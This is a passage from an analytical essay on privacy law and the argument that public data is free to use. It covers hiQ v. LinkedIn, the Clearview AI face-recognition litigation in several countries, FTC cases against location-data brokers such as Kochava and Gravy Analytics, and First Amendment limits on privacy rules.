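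Some accounts of the ruling blur this difference. *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can Freely Scrape* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, says that Chen granted LinkedIn's motion on the contract claim, but its opening summary doesn't mention that he granted it only in part. The post also reports that hiQ lost its claim for interference with its contracts, the claim that had supported the injunction.

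The parties settled in December 2022. In a *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), filed in the Northern District of California, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, whether logged in or not. It also had to delete its LinkedIn data and the software that collected or analysed that data. The list of files to destroy includes collections named "risk_report" and "hiq_prediction".

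hiQ also conceded that LinkedIn could establish liability under the CFAA, based partly on its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. This does not reverse Berzon's interpretation, because the concession came from a defunct company and not from a court. hiQ's former lawyers make a similar point in Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say About the Legality of Data Scraping*, where they argue that the contract rulings leave her reasoning about public data intact. They had an obvious interest in that view, but the documents support it.

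The order to delete the predictions did more for the employees than any earlier ruling, but it was based on a contract between LinkedIn and hiQ. The ban applies to scraping "without express written permission of LinkedIn", so LinkedIn could have allowed another company to make the same predictions, and the employees would have had no say under this judgment.

### Scraping cases since 2022

Platforms have not been able to rely on contract law to stop scraping. Meta and X both sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells data from websites. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), Chen ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. The wording of the terms mattered, since LinkedIn's agreement had claimed to cover visitors as well as registered users.

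A few months later, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup dismissed X's complaint, holding that federal copyright law overrode X's state-law claims about the copying and sale of posts. X's users generally own the rights in what they write, and X has only a non-exclusive licence, so Alsup would not let X use its terms of service to create a private version of copyright.

Copyright also gives people like Maria little protection from profiling. It protects the way she describes her career, but not the facts a model like Keeper needs, such as that she changed jobs in March and learned to use a new program.

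Demand for text to train and supply AI systems has since led to new lawsuits. In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in a California court, alleging that Anthropic had scraped users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. Reddit already licensed posts to Google and OpenAI for payment. In October 2025 it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms in New York under a law against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works, alleging that the scrapers had taken its content from Google's search results. Like hiQ's case, these suits are between a platform and companies that want data written by the platform's users.

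### The case against stronger platform control

If platforms could ban any scraper they disliked, they would decide who may study or compete with them. A journalist investigating whether a platform shows different job advertisements to men and women, for example, might have to copy thousands of pages against the platform's wishes. Berzon warned that companies such as LinkedIn could create "information monopolies" if they had full control over data that they do not own and that they use themselves. hiQ pointed out that search engines and academic researchers also rely on scraping. The Internet Archive, the search engine DuckDuckGo and a group of 30 news organisations were among those that filed briefs in the case.

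LinkedIn replied that open access also has drawbacks, because websites that cannot keep out harmful scrapers may put their pages behind passwords, where the public cannot read them. Berzon accepted the concern but thought the injunction left LinkedIn free to defend itself against attacks and abusive users.

Both arguments treat the public mainly as readers of web pages. How a company uses the data matters more to employees than which company holds it. Excluding hiQ would not have stopped LinkedIn from running Recruiter, and admitting every scraper would have allowed any number of products like hiQ's Keeper. A rule against secretly scoring workers on how likely they are to resign could cover both companies while still letting researchers copy the same profiles to study how people change careers.

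## Clearview AI: face recognition built from public photographs

hiQ copied facts that LinkedIn members had written about themselves. Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of people's faces from public web pages and sells searches of them, now mainly to police forces and other government agencies. After *The New York Times* exposed the business in January 2020, regulators and private litigants on three continents took action against it. Clearview has usually given them the same answer, that the pictures were already public.

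### From a photograph to a name

*The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a British appeal decision by the Upper Tribunal, describes how the system works. Programs called crawlers visit public web pages and copy the images. Clearview discards pictures without a face and keeps the rest, along with each page's address, any caption, and the name and description on a social media profile. The crawlers do not access password-protected pages. Clearview's own general crawler skips sites whose instructions exclude search engines, but its contractors' crawlers ignore those instructions.

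An algorithm then turns each face into a template, a long list of numbers that is similar for different pictures of the same person. In a toy version with three numbers, two photographs of Maria taken years apart might have the templates (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.9, 0.4), which are 0.1 apart. A stranger's template might be (0.7, 0.1, 0.9), which is more than 1 away from Maria's first template.

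To run a search, a police officer uploads a photograph, perhaps from a security camera. The system makes a template from it, looks for similar templates and returns up to 120 pictures with links to the pages they came from. A green circle marks a very close match and an amber one a weaker match. The system gives no percentage, and the officer has to decide whether two pictures show the same person.

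Clearview's algorithm was more than 99% accurate in a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the size of the database makes errors likely. It held over 20 billion images in October 2022, and *60 miliard tváří*, a more recent Czech article by Vlačihová, puts the figure at 60 billion. If the algorithm wrongly matched only one pair of faces in 100 million, a search of 20 billion images would turn up about 200 pictures of other people. Any pictures of the wanted person should rank above these, but if the database has none, every match is wrong.

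### Traits inferred from faces

Clearview's template only identifies a face. Information about the person's beliefs comes from the pages that the search finds. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI*, notes that a search can reveal a person's relationships and political and religious affiliations, depending on where the photographs were taken. The tool that Clearview was testing in September 2026 would gather some of this information automatically.

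Some researchers claim that the face itself reveals such traits. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*, Wang and Kosinski (2018) used photographs from a dating site and reported an AUC of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women from a single picture. They suggested that hormones before birth might affect both orientation and facial features. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) offered a simpler explanation. Gay and straight people differ on average in make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle, so a model could be detecting how people present themselves to possible partners.

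The same objection applies to a 2021 study in which Kosinski predicted political orientation from profile pictures. He and two colleagues later photographed volunteers in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and no make-up or jewellery. The correlation between predicted and actual orientation was about 0.22, too weak to reveal much about any one person. A police force that wanted to know someone's politics would learn far more from the pages Clearview's search returns.

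### Why the law targets the template

Photographs of faces are hard to regulate because newspapers, families and search engines all copy them. A face template has a much narrower use: distinguishing one person from everyone else. If it is stolen, that person cannot change their face as they would a password. Legislators can require consent for templates without restricting ordinary photography.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires a private company to inform people in writing and obtain their written consent before it collects a scan of their face geometry. The Act excludes photographs, but courts have held that it covers a scan made from one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly treats an ordinary portrait as personal data, but a template that can identify someone as biometric data, which has special protection. British tribunals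 applied that rule to Clearview's templates, and Clearview did not dispute that the photographs were personal data.

### Illinois: a free-speech defence and two settlements

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA in 2020. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its analysis of public photographs. In August 2021 Judge Pamela Meyerson, of an Illinois state court, agreed that the First Amendment gave this activity some protection but held that the state could still require consent. A federal judge in Chicago reached a similar result in 2022.

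Clearview and the ACLU settled in May 2022, so no appeals court reviewed Meyerson's reasoning. The settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to the database unless it complied with BIPA, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview also had to stop selling to Illinois police for five years, but could keep its government customers elsewhere.

People across the country had also brought class actions, which a court combined into one case. Under BIPA, a company can owe $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. If only 100,000 people in Illinois each won $1,000, Clearview would owe $100 million. The class estimated that Clearview was worth about $225 million in January 2024, and the mediator said the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions.

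In *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025), Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved an unusual settlement that would give the class the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million, if the company went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could demand 17% of the company's revenue since the approval. Each class member in Illinois would get ten equal portions of the settlement money, those in California, New York and Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one.

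Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represented two objectors, argued that the settlement made class members endorse the activity they had sued over, because they would gain most if Clearview prospered and nothing in the deal required it to stop scraping. In July 2026 a federal appeals court set the approval aside because it found that nobody had separately represented the people who would get only one share. The court saw no inherent problem with paying the class in equity or letting Clearview continue its business, and it returned the case to the lower court.

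Hamilton's view of the claims outside Illinois matters more for the argument from public availability. He called the nationwide claim "speculative", pointing out that the plaintiffs alleged only the scraping and analysis of publicly available photographs, not hacking or deception. He was judging whether a settlement was fair and did not decide that claim. An Ohio resident had the same kind of picture in the same database as an Illinois resident, but the ten-to-one ratio reflects how much weaker the Ohio resident's case was without a law like BIPA.

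### Canada: "publicly available" as a defined term

Canadian privacy laws generally require consent to collect personal information, including photographs. They make an exception for "publicly available" information, but regulations limit what that means. In British Columbia, the exception covers public registries, telephone directories that let subscribers refuse a listing, and publications such as "a magazine, book or newspaper".

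Four Canadian privacy commissioners investigated Clearview together and reported in February 2021 that a public social media post did not fit this exception. They reasoned that people can edit or remove their posts, and that treating every open web page as a publication would undermine this control. Clearview stores its copies indefinitely, so a picture stays in its database even after Maria deletes it from her profile.

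The commissioners also found that Clearview lacked a reasonable purpose, which these laws require separately. People had posted their pictures for other reasons, and the vast majority of them would never be involved in a crime. In December 2021, British Columbia's commissioner ordered Clearview to stop, and the company challenged the order in court.

In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the province's Court of Appeal upheld the order. Justice Iyer found it reasonable to exclude social media because authors write books and newspapers, while users create most social media content. She also agreed that selling searches to the police is a commercial purpose, not law enforcement. This is less convincing, since a company can make money from a service that helps the police. The commissioners' comparison of billions of ordinary people with a small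 number of suspects is a better reason.

An Alberta court had considered a similar order in May 2025. Samra explains that Justice Feasby upheld the same narrow reading of "publicly available" but held that the consent rule, read this way, violated the constitutional right to freedom of expression. Sookman (2025) writes in *Privacy, Internet scraping and Canadian privacy law* that the decision leaves little doubt that search engines may collect what people make public about themselves online. The law firm Dentons points out that a company in Alberta still needs a reasonable purpose, so the ruling did not give Clearview a general right to use the pictures.

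The two courts therefore agreed on what the words meant but did not both rule on whether the restriction was constitutional. In British Columbia, Clearview raised freedom of expression only as a guide to interpreting the exception, and Iyer held that courts may use it that way only when a provision is ambiguous. In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) shows that both sides had filed their arguments by early June. The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* reports that a parallel case in Quebec had not produced a decision on the merits.

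### Europe: fines and a dispute over jurisdiction

European regulators gave the defence little weight, because the GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data even when the data are public. France's regulator reasoned that people who post photographs do not reasonably expect a company to build a face recognition system for police from them. Five countries imposed fines:

| Country | Year | Fine |
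|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.55 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview appealed against the British fine, arguing that the law did not apply to it. It had no office or current customers in the UK, although British organisations had run 721 searches during a trial in 2019 and 2020. The GDPR applies to a foreign company if its use of data is related to monitoring people's behaviour in the territory it covers. In 2023 a lower tribunal accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring by its customers, but ruled that the British regulator had no power over the company because those customers were foreign bodies engaged in law enforcement or national security.

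The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that serving foreign governments did not exempt a private company, and that Clearview's own collection could also count as monitoring. The judges rejected Clearview's argument that monitoring requires someone to examine the data. They said a hotel with a camera running in its lobby monitors its guests even if nobody ever watches the recording, because the hotel makes it in case someone needs it later. Clearview had similarly arranged pictures of people's jobs, families and arrests by face before any customer asked about them.

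This reasoning bears on premise 3, that an inference adds only reasoning to lawful inputs. The lower tribunal had called sorting the templates a mathematical exercise that revealed nothing about behaviour. The Upper Tribunal replied that anyone who wants to monitor people would sort the data by person, which the templates make possible.

Clearview received permission to appeal in December, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the campaign group Privacy International told the court that only states can claim state immunity. Clearview maintains that it does not monitor behaviour. It also says that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026)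 in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. So far the British courts have considered only whether the regulator had jurisdiction. If Clearview loses, a tribunal must still decide whether the company broke the law.

### The comparison with search engines

Clearview's best argument is that ordinary search engines do the same thing. They also copy billions of pages without the consent of the people who appear on them, index the contents and return links. Clearview copies less, since it takes pictures and short pieces of text, while a search engine may save the whole page. Requiring everyone's consent would make web search impossible, which is a serious objection to Canada's broad consent rule.

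But the two services start from different information. A stranger must already know Maria's name to search for it, while an officer using Clearview can start from her face, which is visible whenever she goes out in public. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built this kind of face recognition technology and decided to withhold it.

Premise 2 is that information already exposed carries no privacy interest. People who pass Maria outside a clinic this morning see her face but do not learn her name. Her followers know her name and see the pictures she posts, but they do not know she is at the clinic. She has given neither group the connection between her name and her presence there. A searchable database supplies that connection, much as Charles Medico's rap sheet combined court records that were already public.

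Maria never had complete anonymity, because a friend walking past the clinic could recognise her too, but she has a limited number of friends and most of them are somewhere else. Premise 1, that the person gave the information up voluntarily, is also weak here, because many pictures come from other people's accounts. She may be in the background of a tourist's photograph without knowing it exists.

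Coleman noted that Clearview's database had helped to solve crimes and clear people wrongly accused, so not every use of face search is necessarily wrong. The template seems the better target for regulation, as in Illinois, because a rule about templates can restrict face search without also restricting ordinary search engines.

### Enforcing orders against a company with no local office

The EU fines total about €96 million, but regulators have struggled to collect them from a company with no European office or easily seized assets. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's means of enforcing the GDPR, and says the test is going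 badly.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has specifically banned companies from supplying or using AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies whether or not the pictures were public. However, the Act generally applies to a foreign company only if it supplies the European market or if its system's output is used in the EU. Clearview may therefore fall outside the Act when it copies Europeans' pictures for American police.

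Orders to delete data also face a practical difficulty. Clearview told British Columbia's commissioner that it could not exclude people in the province, but it did not explain why it had been able to take steps to exclude Illinois residents. It had blocked photographs whose metadata placed them in Illinois and stopped making templates from pages with words such as "Chicago" in their web addresses. These measures probably miss most residents' pictures, because only about 2% of the images in the database carried location data. They also would not cover an Illinois resident photographed on holiday in Florida.

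Australia's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview in 2021 to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and delete the ones it had. In 2024 her successor decided not to take further action, although it was unclear whether Clearview had complied. In Canada, Clearview stopped serving customers in July 2020, while under investigation, but continued to collect pictures of people there.

Regulators have more power over Clearview's local customers. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview unlawfully. A fine like that can stop Swedish officers from searching the database, but American officers can still search it to identify a Swede.

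## Data brokers and the Federal Trade Commission: browsing, purchase and location records

Data brokers deal mainly in records that outsiders have to buy, unlike the publicly visible pictures Clearview used to build its database. These records can show which web pages a person read last night and where their phone was on Sunday morning. American courts once dismissed complaints about this trade because customers had handed over the records themselves. Since 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has challenged parts of it as unfair to consumers.

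### How a record reaches a broker

Suppose Maria checks a weather app on her way to an eye clinic. Brokers can learn about her in several steps:

1. The app's developer has built in ready-made code from an advertising company. If Maria lets the app use her location, the code can send that company her coordinates and her mobile advertising ID, a string of letters and numbers that the phone's operating system assigns to the device.
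2. The clinic's web page contains a script or invisible image from another company, which reports that her browser opened the page. Browser extensions and antivirus programs can record every page she visits.
3. Her supermarket's loyalty scheme ties her purchases to her name, e-mail address or phone number.
4. The weather app has space for an advertisement, which an exchange auctions in a fraction of a second. To attract bids, the exchange sends many advertisers a listing that can include Maria's advertising ID and precise location. One bidder wins, but the losers have received her details too.
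5. Brokers buy such records from app developers and from each other, and join them wherever two files share an ID, an e-mail address or a phone number.

A company can collect data from advertising auctions without placing advertisements. According to the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC accused the Georgia broker Mobilewalla of keeping IDs and locations from auctions it had lost, linking them to people's identities and selling the result, in breach of its contracts with the exchanges. Commissioners Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter called this the FTC's first action against the use of auction data.

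The FTC's December 2024 complaint *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc.* describes a Virginia broker that claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices. Gravy wanted coordinates accurate to about a metre, which can place someone in a particular room of a building. It bought all its location data from suppliers and generally had no contact with the people it tracked. Its subsidiary Venntel sold the data to government customers.

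### From visits to labels

Brokers often sell audience segments, which are lists of devices whose owners appear to share a trait. To build one from location data, a broker draws a virtual boundary around a building, lists every advertising ID that appeared inside it during certain hours, and attaches a label. The broker Gravy Analytics offered more than 1,100 segments, from "McDonald's Breakfast Diners" to "Likely Republican Voter". Its "New Parents/Expecting" segment consisted of people who had attended events such as birthing classes and breastfeeding groups. For one customer, Gravy listed the devices that had visited particular churches, gave the date of each visit, and sorted the devices by how often they had visited. It also listed people who had attended events about breast cancer.

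Mobilewalla's segments included pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. CyberScoop reports that in June 2020 the company analysed the racial backgrounds of people protesting over the killing of George Floyd.

A segment is an inference and can be wrong. For example, a simple geofence around a birthing class would also label the midwife who teaches it as expecting, because her phone is in the same room as the parents. The FTC did not say how often Gravy's labels were wrong.

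The advertising ID gives people little anonymity. A phone's locations at night and during working hours usually reveal who owns it, and other companies sell tables that match IDs to names. The FTC's complaint cites a group that used location data to show that a Catholic priest had visited places associated with LGBTQ people, and he lost his position as a result. Gravy also sold a "persona" product that let a customer enter a device's ID and see every label attached to it. By its own count, Gravy had labelled more than 250 million devices.

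### American Express and its cardholders

Companies were categorizing consumers and selling the results before smartphones existed. In 1992 New York's attorney general revealed that American Express was sorting its cardholders into six tiers by their spending, with names such as "Rodeo Drive Chic" and "Value Oriented". The company rented lists to shops of the cardholders most likely to buy from them, and offered categories such as skiers, recent movers and people with children. Cardholders sued American Express over these practices.

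An Illinois appeals court ruled against American Express customers in *Patrick E. Dwyer v. American Express Company*. Buckley (1995) reasoned that anyone who uses the card is "voluntarily, and necessarily, giving information" that will reveal their habits if the company analyses it. The court therefore held that American Express did not intrude on its customers by compiling that information and renting it out. Buckley inferred that the company was free to analyse and sell the information because customers had given it voluntarily, without offering any further argument.

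The word "necessarily" weakens the point. A cardholder can't pay by card without creating a record, so using the card shows that she wanted to pay, not that she wanted American Express to classify her. Solove's objection about the shopper who buys soap and lotion applies here too.

The cardholders also claimed that American Express had appropriated their names. Buckley rejected the claim because a single name was worth little or nothing, and the company had created the value by sorting and combining names. Six years earlier, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court had treated compilation as a reason to protect Charles Medico in the case about his criminal record.

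Their claim under the state's consumer fraud law came closer to succeeding. Buckley accepted that they had sufficiently alleged a deceptive practice, since some customers might have stopped using the card if they had known about the analysis. But the law compensated only people who had suffered damage, and he thought the only possible damage was "a surfeit of unwanted mail". The Appellate Court of Illinois later ruled for Sears in a similar suit over cardholder information the retailer had passed to marketers.

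### The test for an unfair practice

The FTC does not have to prove a privacy tort. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair business practices, and since 1994 the Act has let the Commission call a practice unfair only if it passes three tests:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

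A practice can meet all three tests for unfairness under Section 5 of the FTC Act without amounting to intrusion or publicity in tort law. Section 5 also prohibits deception, but that rule is less useful against a broker that has never made a promise to the people whose data it holds. Cambridge Analytica's profiling of survey-takers' friends raised the same difficulty.

In the Gravy complaint, the FTC counted the loss of privacy as an injury in itself, along with the risk of stigma, discrimination and violence. People could not avoid these harms because they did not know that Gravy had their data. One supplier's app asked for location permission under the words "Let's get you some cash" and said that location would help users find nearby offers, but did not mention brokers or government buyers. On benefits, the FTC argued that Gravy could have removed sensitive places and segments at reasonable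 cost. That is plausible, but the complaint gives no figures. Ferguson made the point more convincingly by observing that anonymised data would remain valuable to advertisers.

### Kochava tests the theory in court

Most of the FTC's targets settled without litigating. The FTC sued Kochava, an Idaho data broker, in August 2022, and the company litigated for almost four years. Among these cases, only Kochava's led to court rulings on the FTC's legal theory.

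In May 2023 the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho dismissed the FTC's complaint against Kochava but let the agency try again. The court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* rejected Kochava's argument that a practice is unfair only if it also breaks some other law or public policy, although a federal appeals court elsewhere had accepted a similar argument in 2018. But Judge Winmill found that the FTC had alleged only that buyers "could" use the data to harm people, not that they were likely to. He also considered the alleged loss of privacy too slight, partly because inferences from location alone can be unreliable.

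The new complaint covered more of Kochava's products, including profiles with up to 300 facts about each of more than 300 million people, and records of which apps were on a phone, such as a Muslim prayer app or one for monitoring cancer. The complaint also gave examples of people harmed when other companies sold similar data. In *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2024), Judge Winmill allowed the case to continue.

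Winmill found that Kochava offered comprehensive collections designed to give a full picture of each person, not merely "bits and pieces" that buyers could lawfully get elsewhere. This resembles the reasoning about Medico's record and weakens premise 2 of the argument from public availability, that information already exposed carries no privacy interest. Kochava also objected that its data revealed things only by inference. Winmill answered that Kochava was now accused of drawing the inferences itself, and that someone's daily use of an app for managing cancer treatment "leaves little to the imagination".

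At this stage, the judge had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, though Kochava denied that customers could buy and combine all of its datasets. He found the claim plausible, but no court ever decided whether the FTC could prove it.

### What the orders forbade

The antivirus company Avast had promised to protect its users from online tracking. Between 2014 and 2020, according to the FTC, its subsidiary Jumpshot sold their browsing histories to more than 100 buyers. The histories revealed health concerns, religious beliefs and political leanings. The Record reports that Jumpshot also offered to let customers track people who had visited a specific web address. Avast agreed in 2024 to pay $16.5 million. The case was easier than the others because it involved deception as well as unfairness.

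| Company | What it sold | What the order forbade |
|---|---|---|
| Avast | Browsing histories | Selling browsing data from its own products for advertising |
| X-Mode | Location records | Selling or using precise records of visits to sensitive places |
| Gravy Analytics and Venntel | Location records and segments | Selling or using such records, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement |
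| Mobilewalla | Location records, segments and auction data | Selling or sharing such records, with similar exceptions, and collecting auction data for any purpose except taking part in the auction |
| Kochava | Location records, profiles and segments | Selling or disclosing precise records of visits to sensitive places |

These orders restrict sensitive inferences mainly by restricting the data behind them. Avast also had to delete any products or algorithms that Jumpshot had derived from the browsing data, much as hiQ had to delete its predictions. X-Mode may not use visits to sensitive places in any product, which seems to rule out an audience segment of churchgoers. But the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* quotes an exception in X-Mode's order for converting the records into something other than location data. The drafters probably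 wanted to let X-Mode strip out the sensitive details, but read literally, the exception might also cover the bare label "churchgoer".

### Is the inference itself unfair?

In the Gravy case, the FTC went further and charged the company separately with selling sensitive inferences. Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, voted for the settlement but dissented from this charge. He agreed that Gravy had acted unfairly by selling precise location data tied to individuals and by failing to check that people had consented to its collection. But he argued that the FTC Act does not limit what a company may conclude from data it holds lawfully. He compared the broker to a private investigator who follows a man through public streets, sees him enter a church or a hospital, and sells a client the conclusion that the man is religious or ill.

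This clearly states premises 3 and 4, but the comparison has limits. An investigator has to choose whom to follow, and following someone for a year would be very expensive, while Gravy offered customers at least three years of past records. The FTC also alleged that the data revealed details about people that nobody could learn by watching public places.

Ferguson's other objection is harder to answer. He called the Commission's list of sensitive traits arbitrary because it included attending a protest, which people do to be seen, but left out owning a gun, which many Americans would want to keep private. Differences between the Commission's orders support his point. X-Mode's list of sensitive places included prisons, union offices and associations serving particular ethnic groups, while Kochava's omits all three and adds military sites. But legislatures' lists are also partly political,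 so the objection is mainly a reason for Congress, rather than the FTC, to decide which traits are sensitive, as Ferguson also concluded.

His alternative would still give Maria some protection. He proposed treating inferences like the data behind them, so a company would need adequate consent to sell either. Under a strict version of that rule, an app could not sell the inference that she has diabetes just because she had agreed to share her location for a weather forecast.

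### Kochava in 2026

Kochava and the FTC proposed a settlement in May 2026, and Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho signed the *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) on 25 June. The order lasts ten years, and Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The company and its subsidiary may sell or disclose precise records of visits to places such as clinics, churches, schools and homeless shelters only if the person visiting has a direct relationship with them, has expressly consented and has asked for a service that needs the data.

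The article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, whose authors include two former FTC officials, criticises the order because, unlike X-Mode's, it does not ban the use of such records. Kochava could still sort people internally and decide which advertisements they see. The criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because the FTC's proposed *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) also requires the subsidiary to stop using any supplied location data for which it cannot confirm consent. Kochava must do the same if it returns to that business.

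The order does not mention audience segments or inferences. If people have consented to the collection of their location, it is unclear whether Kochava may sell the label "weekly churchgoer" without the coordinates. The order is close to Ferguson's 2024 position in that it regulates consent and the raw records but has no separate rule about conclusions drawn from them.

### Why the FTC's cases may not last

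A settlement binds only the company that signs it, so another broker can argue that selling the same records is lawful. The FTC would then have to bring a new case with few court rulings to rely on. Winmill described the Commission's theories of injury as "somewhat novel" in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), and the settlement prevented an appeals court from reviewing those theories.

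The Commission's priorities also change with administrations. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) notes that Republicans tend to rely less on unfairness. In Privacy Daily's *Ex-FTC Enforcer Sees Laxer Privacy Approach Under Ferguson* (2025), a former FTC enforcer predicted that Republicans would probably abandon the previous majority's view that companies should never sell certain sensitive location data.

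That prediction was only partly right. The Commission had just two active members, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Blog Updates May 3-8, 2026* (2026), but it still pursued Kochava to a settlement. It accepted weaker terms than X-Mode's and no payment. Meanwhile, some states have banned the sale of precise location data, according to Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026).

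In December 2024 another federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, proposed a general rule that would have treated many brokers as credit reporting agencies. A broker could then have sold data about someone's income or debts, for example, only for a purpose that credit reporting law permits, and would have had to keep the data accurate. The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, so the FTC still has to proceed mostly one company at a time.

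### Proving an injury in a private lawsuit

Maria cannot sue under the FTC Act, which only the Commission enforces. To sue in federal court under another law, she must show a concrete injury. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit bureau TransUnion had compared customers' names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and flagged thousands of innocent people as possible matches. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a dealer refused to sell him a car.

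The Court held that 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could seek damages over the false label, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the label had stayed in TransUnion's files. The Court compared this to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a drawer.

By this reasoning, a broker that wrongly labels Maria diabetic and keeps the label to itself has probably not caused her an injury that a federal court will recognise. She has a better case if the broker sells the label to an insurer, but she may never find out about the sale. The FTC, by contrast, can act against a practice that is merely likely to cause injury.

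Kochava's users brought a class action against the company. MediaPost's *Kochava Privacy Settlement Granted Final Approval* reports that the settlement imposed a two-year injunction on Kochava. The seven lead plaintiffs received $2,500 each, and their lawyers received about $1.5 million. The other class members received no money because Kochava said it could not afford to pay them, but they kept the right to seek damages later.

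### Prices set by personal data

A shop that infers from Maria's receipts that she has diabetes could charge her more for sugar-free food, which she may be less willing than other customers to give up. The FTC began a study of personalised pricing in 2024 and published staff summaries in January 2025. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) objected that the outgoing Democratic majority had rushed out the summaries after only a couple of months of evidence.

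States have since acted on their own. New York requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Customers can then shop elsewhere, if another shop offers a better price without using their data to set it. Maryland went further with a ban, effective October 2026, on using personal data to set food prices.

The Maryland law bans one use of data, so a shopper does not have to trace how the shop learned about her, and nobody has to decide which of her traits are sensitive. The law does not restrict other uses, so Maria's supermarket could still infer that she has diabetes, and the price of a hotel room or a pair of running shoes could still depend on what a broker knows about her.

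## Sorrell v. IMS Health and California's opinion on inferences: free speech against privacy law

Maryland's ban on using personal data to price food doesn't restrict what shops say about their customers. But many other privacy laws restrict what a company may disclose or sell, and American companies can challenge those laws under the First Amendment. Premise 4, that anyone who has lawfully obtained information is free to use and share it, is therefore partly a matter of constitutional law in the United States, so a legislature can't simply repeal it.

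Its defenders have a strong case. Biographers, reporters and former employees often repeat true facts that their subjects would rather keep private. If the state could punish them whenever a subject objected, it could suppress a good deal of history and journalism, and officials would be among the first to seek such punishment. Speakers also may not know how a subject feels about a fact, even though they know how they obtained it.

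### Names in public records

In 1972 an Atlanta television station named a 17-year-old victim of rape and murder. Its reporter had read the name in indictments that a court clerk showed him. The victim's father sued for invasion of privacy and lost in *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), which Judge Gallagher later relied on against William Wolf. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a state that opens a record to the public cannot then punish the press for reporting it accurately.

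*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) extended this protection beyond court records. A sheriff's department had left a report naming a rape victim in its press room, and a newspaper printed her name although a Florida statute prohibited it. A man then telephoned her mother and threatened to rape the victim again. A jury awarded the victim $100,000, but the Supreme Court reversed. It applied the test from *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), under which a state may punish the publication of lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public significance only to serve an interest "of the highest order".

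The Court had three objections to the Florida statute. The sheriff's department could have protected the victim by leaving her name out of the report. The statute made the newspaper liable whether or not it had been careless, and even if many people already knew the name. And the statute applied only to the mass media, so a neighbour who spread the name out of malice would not have violated it.

The Court refused to hold that truthful publication is always protected, and both cases were about news of a crime. A broker that sells Maria's diabetes score to an insurer is telling one customer something of no public significance, so these decisions support a newspaper's free speech claim far more than the broker's.

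### Vermont's ban on marketing with doctors' records

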